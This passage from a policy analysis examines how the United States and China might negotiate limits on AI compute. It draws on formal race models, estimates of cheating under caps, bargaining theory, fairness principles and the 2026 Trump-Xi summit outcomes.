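The side that is behind has reason to fear its rival's AI whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "strategic monopoly", which would leave other countries at its mercy. For example, AI might locate an opponent's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the opponent unable to retaliate.

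Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and would sabotage a threatening project before it finished. The sabotage would start with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes on data centers. Burying a data center to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Each side can therefore stop the other's bid for dominance, a standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to nuclear mutual assured destruction. Two countries at parity would have less reason to attack each other's projects.

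Anthropic expects the side that is behind to react differently, and describes an overwhelming American advantage in AI as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". China's present behavior doesn't settle how that side would react under a treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to accept models one to two years behind America's, and its planners mostly don't believe in superintelligence. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign a treaty against it would probably find the same gap much more alarming.

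The side that is behind may also take more risks with its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, choosing unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. The setback affects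 only the winner, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a risk to everyone.

Fear of sabotage is a stronger argument for avoiding a decisive lead than for equal compute. A country with 10 units of compute can hack or bomb the data centers of a country with 75. If both know this, they can deter each other without equal numbers of chips.

Plan A goes further and brings the two countries close to parity. As Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's reasoning, China is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would be in its favor and give it a reason to sign. Forethought objects that this would be dangerous if the deal failed. China would have much more compute relative to the United States than before, and would know the best algorithms. With its industrial advantage as well, it might end up dominant. Forethought thinks this could produce a single global dictator. It still judges that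 Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

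A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the others. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the follower can win by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. Its chance of success equals its level of precautions, so it can expect about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most precaution the leader can take without giving the follower a reason to cut its own and win.

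With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 cuts that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 or more cuts it to zero. In an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. These results are the clearest formal argument for a lead. But a leader that doubles its lead in a way that also doubles its rival's enmity is no safer than before.

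This table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when μ is 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Knowing about each other's progress raises it too, because a leader that knows its rival is close drops precautions to stay ahead. This result may not apply to inspections, even though they let each side learn what the other has, because teams in the model can use what they learn only to decide how careful to be. They can't agree on a limit, catch cheating or sabotage a project.

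The model also leaves out important features of competition between countries. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond as a rival catches up. In the model, one team wins everything, whereas a country whose models are a few months behind can still use them. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, including uncertain knowledge, levels of enmity that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

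### Races in which rivals can respond

Later models let the players react to each other, and some reach different conclusions about ties and information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk is greater the further above it that firm is.

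If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk racing is not stable. When firms restrain themselves, a leader stops at some distance above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Tied firms pause together unless they are already too far above the threshold. A tie can therefore be safe in this model, because each firm can see the other pausing and knows that a disaster would ruin both.

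Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is the opposite of the 2013 result about information, and their model is closer to an inspected agreement. The model is about companies, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. When the risk is high, the firms in its model want to stop only if their rivals do, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition.

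*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to parity that comes from sharing research findings. Gan models three companies moving from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If the companies instead published every finding immediately, they would choose the slower pace without a rule, because none of them could get ahead.

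Plan A would also have companies publish nearly all their research. But Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and keep some findings private. He also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, which is a problem for any plan to use up a lead by slowing down. His figures depend on inputs he chose for illustration, including the 75%.

Two works outside this formal tradition argue that seeking a lead has drawbacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder.

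### How many months the American lead is worth

Even a large advantage in compute gives only a short lead in time. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

The gap between published models is much smaller. In May, Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. Chan told a House committee in April that China's top models were "several months or more" behind. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March. That 2.7% lead is a difference in scores and may still amount to some months of work.

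These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be wider. Anthropic notes that Chinese developers have also begun to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons based on downloadable models may understate China's capabilities.

The gap is small partly because no American developer has all of America's compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written for its earlier AI 2027 scenario, estimated Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If China put most of its chips into one project, it could match a single American company even with far fewer chips in total than America. Chinese developers also learn from published research and, according to Anthropic, copy American models by training on their outputs.

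If the leader stops completely, the follower takes longer to catch up than the number of months it was behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Each month, copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap, so copying slows as the gap shrinks. The follower needs ln(1 + *u*)/δ months to catch up, where *u* is the ratio of copying to its own research when the leader stops.

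If about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying and about 13% of the gap closes each month, this gives the 12 months cited earlier for a follower six months behind. A follower that starts only three months behind and copies at the same rate must already be doing more of its own research to keep pace, and it catches up in a little under four months. That is toward the low end of Greenblatt's range for a company's head start.

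The same study estimates the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research, and 27% if both pause for that year. So in the first year, a leader six months ahead gains little from having its rival pause too. But a joint pause can last longer, and a second year cuts the risk to 7%. A leader that paused alone for two years would lose its lead.

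These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes. If the other country's project remains dangerous, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

How the leader uses its time matters too. Suppose it slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high, instead of pausing. In the model, this cuts its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. But if the follower is racing, the slowdown raises the world's chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down mostly near the end, which lets a less careful follower catch up when the models are most dangerous.

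### What changes once both sides are under a limit

An effective cap on training stops both sides at the same point, so safety researchers get extra time without the leader needing a lead. The leader isn't allowed to use its spare chips to train anything better, but it still benefits from being able to run more copies of permitted models and from having a reserve in case the other side cheats.

The value of that reserve depends on how much compute the agreement allows. Plan A estimates that inspectors would fail to find about 1.5% of chips. At the baseline, 1.5% of the world's stock is 1.5 units, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose one side secretly uses that much for a year on the forbidden run, which takes 60 unit-months. Then the deal collapses, the cheater adds its declared chips to the run, and the honest side starts from nothing.

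| Limits (leader / laggard) | Who cheats | Cheater then needs | Honest side needs | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 10 | Laggard | 3.7 months | 0.8 months | Honest side, by 2.9 months |
| 75 / 10 | Leader | 0.5 months | 6 months | Cheater, by 5.5 months |
| 75 / 25 | Laggard | 1.6 months | 0.8 months | Honest side, by 0.8 months |
| 40 / 40 | Either | 1 month | 1.5 months | Cheater, by 0.5 months |
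| 5 / 5 | Either | 6.5 months | 12 months | Cheater, by 5.5 months |

A lead lets the leader absorb this much cheating. It doesn't protect the laggard, which would lose by 5.2 months even if the leader were honest. At parity the cheater always finishes first, but with 40 units each its advantage is only about two weeks. With 5 units each, the same hidden chips give it almost the same advantage as the leader has today. A very low common ceiling therefore needs much better inspections than a high one, and the difference between a lead and parity matters most when limits are low.

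These figures leave out better algorithms, which would help the hidden project finish sooner. They also depend on the cheater using its hidden chips efficiently, which may be difficult if it has to scatter them among many sites.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that deals between equals are harder to sustain. If two countries pause at the same level of capability, one that secretly resumes is ahead at once, so the deal can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a lead becomes decisive at 12 months of full-speed progress, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 12 months. After that, adequate monitoring would cost more than the deal is worth to them. If a six-month lead is decisive, they can't sustain the pause at all. In the standard case, with a follower six months behind, the pause can last almost 19 months.

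But a lead also weakens the deal if the leader expects to win too much from a race. The standard case assumes that each country would end up with half the control if they raced. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the pause could last only about 11 months. At 60%, it could last only three months. A larger stock of compute probably widens both the gap in capability, which gives the leader more time to notice cheating, and the gap in what each side would win from a race, which gives the follower more reason to cheat.

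Part of the time limit comes from the assumption that compute doubles every six months during the pause. Over two years, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7, even though neither side trains anything new. A cap on chip stocks would stop that decline, so a lead in capability would protect the leader for longer.

The best compromise may be the same training limit for both sides and a moderate lead in chips, such as 75 to 25. At that ratio, the leader can still respond to a year of hidden work by the laggard, and the laggard is much less exposed than at 75 to 10. Nobody knows how large a lead Beijing would tolerate before it considered sabotage. When permitted totals are as high as 40 units each, a lead adds little protection against cheating on this scale. The argument for keeping a larger lead then depends mostly on trusting the leader with more power, and people who don't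 trust either government that far have little reason to accept it.

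## Which rule both governments could accept

A compute rule that is safe and easy to check could still fail if one government would rather have no agreement. Bargaining theorists start with what each side would get without a deal and count a rule as acceptable only if both sides do better under it.

### A bargain worth ten points

Suppose an open race is worth 6 points to the leader and 1 to the laggard. The points measure everything a government cares about, including safety, income and power, so they are not units of compute. An agreement would be worth 10 points to the two together, because it would avoid some of the danger and expense of racing. They would then have 3 extra points to divide.

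| Division | Leader | Laggard | Change from no deal (leader / laggard) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 5 | 5 | −1 / +4 | Leader refuses |
| Equal gains | 7.5 | 2.5 | +1.5 / +1.5 | Both gain |
| Proportional | 8.6 | 1.4 | +2.6 / +0.4 | Both gain |

Both sides gain from any division that gives the leader between 6 and 9 points and the laggard the rest. If they can transfer points to each other without loss, the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 splits the gain equally. Proportional division keeps the original ratio of 6 to 1 and gives the leader about 86% of the gain.

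The laggard might refuse proportional division even though it would be slightly better off. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and another can veto the split, people often reject offers of less than a fifth, even though doing so leaves them with nothing. Proportional division would give the laggard 14% of the gain. Governments may be more calculating than people in a laboratory, but they also have to defend the deal at home.

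Equal limits on compute need not produce equal totals. A common ceiling of 100 units does little to help a laggard that can't get chips, so it might be worth 7 points to the leader and 3 to the laggard, in which case both would sign. A ceiling of 40 units would take away nearly half the leader's chips and is much more likely to leave it with less than 6 points.

### Paying for equality

If a ceiling of 40 units did give each government 5 points, a side payment could make it acceptable to both. The laggard would have to give the leader more than 1 point and less than 4. A transfer of 2.5 points would make their gains equal.

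Chip sales are one way to pay. Under that ceiling, the United States would have to give up 35 units and China could add 30, so American companies could sell most of their surplus to China instead of scrapping it. Those 30 units equal 6 million H100-equivalents, which would bring in about $68 billion even at a third of the H100's $34,000 price. Spreading deliveries over several years would also let Washington withhold the remaining chips if China broke the agreement.

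But China would have to want the chips. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Beijing could also offer a guaranteed supply of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. It restricted exports of them in response to American tariffs in 2025. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September, so Washington would value such a guarantee. The two governments already bargain across unrelated goods. At the same summit, China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

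The laggard might accept a freeze if the leader offered concessions in return. If a freeze were worth 9.5 points to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, the laggard would sign only if the leader gave it concessions worth more than half a point, perhaps by loosening export controls.

### Why equality, the status quo and round numbers stand out

Two sides may both gain from many possible divisions, but they still have to settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often do this by choosing the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of the same place and time.

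Equality stands out because neither side has to justify a bigger number. The status quo stands out because both sides are already there, and under a strict freeze they can sign without agreeing on the exact ratio. Round ratios stand out because any other number looks like the result of one side's calculations. For example, Japan accepted a 60% ratio in the naval talks of 1921 and 1922, and Washington capped H200 sales to China at 50% of American sales.

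But these focal points favor different sides, which can stop them from working. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one experiment, two players who could not communicate each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices matched. X stands out slightly because it comes first. The last column gives the chance that two randomly paired players would match.

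| Pay if both choose X (player 1 / player 2) | Pay if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 / $5 | $5 / $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 / $5.10 | $5.10 / $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 / $10 | $10 / $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the two players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, they matched less than 50% of the time, which is worse than tossing coins. Most chose the letter that paid their partner more, but when the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the letter that paid themselves more. Focal points worked better in Schelling's earlier informal trial, where about seven in ten players on each side still chose heads over tails with payoffs of $3 and $2.

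The United States and China can talk and revise their offers, so they would not fail in quite this way. But the choice between a freeze and equal stocks matters far more to them than ten cents, and each government can call the rule it prefers the obvious one. Focal points should help more with details that neither side cares much about, such as whether to review the limits after two years or 26 months.

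### Four ideas of a fair share

Negotiators usually defend a number by appealing to a principle of fairness. The next table applies four such principles to the 85 units that the two countries hold in the standard example. It measures need by the rough size of each economy.

| Principle | United States / China | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 75 / 10 | No change |
| Need, by economic output at market exchange rates | 52 / 33 | Gives up 23 |
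| Equal states | 42.5 / 42.5 | Gives up 32.5 |
| Need, by economic output adjusted for local prices | 36 / 49 | Gives up 39 |
| Population | 17 / 68 | Gives up 58 |

Existing shares favor the country that invested first, and China can object that American export controls helped produce them.

Treating states as equals works well for a limit on training runs, since nobody would mind if Luxembourg had the same limit as China. But an equal limit on national compute stocks would let Luxembourg hold 40 units, or 8 million H100-equivalents, which is four times what China has now.

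Need is harder to apply because either government can choose a measure that suits it. The American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but China's is about a third larger when adjusted for local prices. For much the same reason, Hughes refused in 1921 to base naval limits on need.

A limit based on population would favor China most. The United States has about one H100-equivalent for every 23 people, and China has one for every 700. If the United States made no cuts, China would need about 308 units to match it per person, which is three times the world's present stock. If China stayed at 10 units, the United States would have to cut its stock to 2.4.

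Beijing might not want to rely on population, however, because other countries could do the same. If everyone in the world had an equal share of the present stock, China would get 17 units, the United States 4 and India 18. China would gain only 7 units and have less than India.

Governments also change principles when their position changes. Washington was behind in missile launchers in 1972, when the Senate demanded equality in the Jackson amendment. It is ahead in compute today and would probably prefer limits based on existing shares.

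### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The results they announced on AI include no limit on chips, training runs or data centers.

Trump and Xi disagreed in public before their September meeting had ended. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI's development under human control.

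On September 26 the two governments announced the AI dialogue and incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define "incident". According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

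American officials also ruled out anything much larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan.

In a speech before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official agenda has come to any of the five rules, since governments that shared a testing method could later agree on a capability threshold. But exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to stop a model that fails the tests.

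The leaders then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", which they had not defined, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

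The scope of this understanding is unclear. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" military operations, which is much narrower. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control and doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

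In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Writing before the May summit, McGuire called that a sensible step but thought nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. If Bessent's account is right, the leaders have now extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons. But an army can still use AI to find targets and plan attacks as long as a person approves them, so neither side has given up much.

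The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese official texts repeat two principles that bear on the choice of rule, the first of which is equality. In a Global AI Governance Initiative text published by its Ministry of Commerce, China calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a United Nations meeting that AI governance should rest on sovereign equality, with "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

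The other is development. In the same speech, Ma said governance should protect every country's right to develop AI. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks governments to "put equal emphasis on development and security", and in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) it describes AI as an international public good.

A common ceiling on training runs would satisfy "equal rules" even though it leaves the two countries' stocks of compute unequal. A freeze would be much harder to reconcile with "equal benefits" or a right to develop. Extra room for the weaker side fits the language about development best, although it treats the two countries differently.

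These texts are mostly addressed to the whole world, especially developing countries whose support China wants, so they may reveal little about what Chinese negotiators would accept in private.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 extends the government's position on arms control to AI, cyberspace and outer space. Mokry says in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025) that Beijing now presents itself as helping to write the rules and disputes American behavior more forcefully. In nuclear talks, Beijing has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut first because they have by far the largest arsenals. If it took the same view of compute, it would ask for American cuts before accepting a limit of its own.

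### Friedman's dilemma

Friedman argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are the ones most likely to repel Washington. He is referring to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would give Chinese companies access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would instead repel Beijing, which would see it as containment enforced by technology.

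Better inspections can show whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. Friedman notes that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

He also thinks China might not agree even if it fully understands the danger. Its leaders might still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI developed with foreigners, if the stronger AI meant exposing research, restricting the military and loosening the Communist Party's control.

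The American side has obstacles of its own, because private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but bad at independent auditing, and that the opposite is true of the United States. A stock limit would need both strengths, since each government would have to control its companies' chip purchases and let foreigners count the chips.

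The dilemma is strongest for the extreme rules. In the ten-point example, the leader would reject equal totals and the laggard would reject a harsh freeze, but both could accept any rule that gives the leader between 6 and 9 points. Friedman's argument rules out a deal only if no such middle range exists. That could happen if any lead in AI eventually becomes decisive, because the two sides can't share a decisive lead, or if the laggard would use its gains to demand more later. If neither is true, both governments might accept a moderate ratio combined with payments, even if neither liked it.

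### Shared danger

The best answer to Friedman is that a race may be worth much less than either government now thinks. Suppose the original values of 6 and 1 ignore a chance *p* that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and that an agreement worth 10 points would prevent it. Without a deal, the leader can then expect only 6(1 − *p*) points. If *p* is above 1/6, that is less than 5, so the leader does better with an equal split of 5 points each than with a race.

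Fear of catastrophe also makes a freeze easier to accept. A laggard offered 0.5 points would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above one in two. But at that level of fear, both governments would accept either a harsh freeze or full equality, so they would still have to agree on which one.

The two governments don't yet seem very afraid of the same thing. McGuire says they share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from groups that might use them to make biological weapons, but he thinks China worries more about falling further behind. In November, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to race, but it would have a reason to stop if it feared losing control of AI.

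### Export controls as leverage

The tighter export controls that McGuire wants would also leave China worse off without a deal. He prefers tightening controls to loosening them and hoping for good faith, or to waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In the example, suppose tighter controls change the value of having no deal to 7 points for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. Splitting the remaining 2.5 points equally now gives them 8.25 and 1.75, so the leader gets 0.75 points more than it did before the controls. Tighter controls might also correct Chinese optimism about a race. If the leader thinks a race is worth 7 points to itself and the laggard thinks it is worth 4 to itself, they need at least 11 points between them, and no 10-point deal can satisfy both. McGuire says Beijing believes it can close its eight-month gap, and he wants to change that belief.

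But the leverage meant to produce a deal can also prevent one. If controls worked so well that a race became worth 9.6 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, the total would exceed 10, and the leader would have no reason to sign.

People also disagree about how export controls affect trust. A supporter can argue that Washington should release chips only in exchange for limits, because China would have less reason to agree once it had the chips. An opponent can reply that Washington already has plenty of leverage but has not convinced China that a limit would be more than another form of containment. Washington could address both concerns by keeping the controls during negotiations and writing down exactly which ones it would lift, and in return for what. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among his first steps. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks entirely,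 which would rule out this trade.

### Smaller first steps

Friedman thinks cooperation is possible if it starts with narrow obligations that either side can reverse. Besides export relief, he suggests that the two governments notify each other of certain activities, allow limited visits to declared civilian clusters, and jointly test for specific catastrophic abilities. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

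The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing practices fit this approach. Visits to a few declared sites would be a larger step. They would help with any later numerical limit, because inspectors from both countries would learn how to count chips and how much access they need. But if each step took a year, the leader's stock would grow from 75 units to more than 1,300 after three steps, at 2.6-fold annual growth, and any limit based on holdings at that time would start from the larger figure.

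An equal ceiling on training runs, with a side arrangement on chip sales, is probably the numerical deal with the best chance. Beijing could tell its public that the same rule applied to both countries, and Washington would keep its larger stock of chips. But Washington could change its export licenses at any time, so Beijing might insist on putting the sales into the agreement.

Neither government has officially responded to any of the five rules as a treaty proposal, so their likely views in this table are inferences, except in the last row. The final column gives the closest thing on record to an official response.

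| Rule | Washington's likely view | Beijing's likely view | On record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on stocks | Against, because it stops far more American growth | Against, unless it is short and a race looks worse | Trump opposes strong regulation but accepts "minimum guardrails". Beijing claims a right to develop AI. |
| Common ceiling on training runs | Possible if it comes to fear losing control of AI | The easiest numerical limit to accept | Beijing asks for "equal rules". Washington rejects global governance of AI. |
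| Common ceiling on stocks | Against any ceiling that requires deep cuts | For, if it can get the chips to grow | Bessent says American companies must keep their lead. |
| Fixed ratio near today's | Easier to accept than equal stocks | Against, unless large concessions come with it | Washington caps H200 sales by ratio. Beijing asks for "equal benefits". |
| Extra room for the laggard | Against, unless growth is slow and conditional | For, especially with chip sales | Washington tightened chip controls in November. Beijing stresses development. |
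| Capability threshold | Possible for terrorist risks such as biological weapons | Possible for the same risks, if tests don't expose its models | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices. |
| Talks without a limit | Accepts | Accepts | Both agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. |
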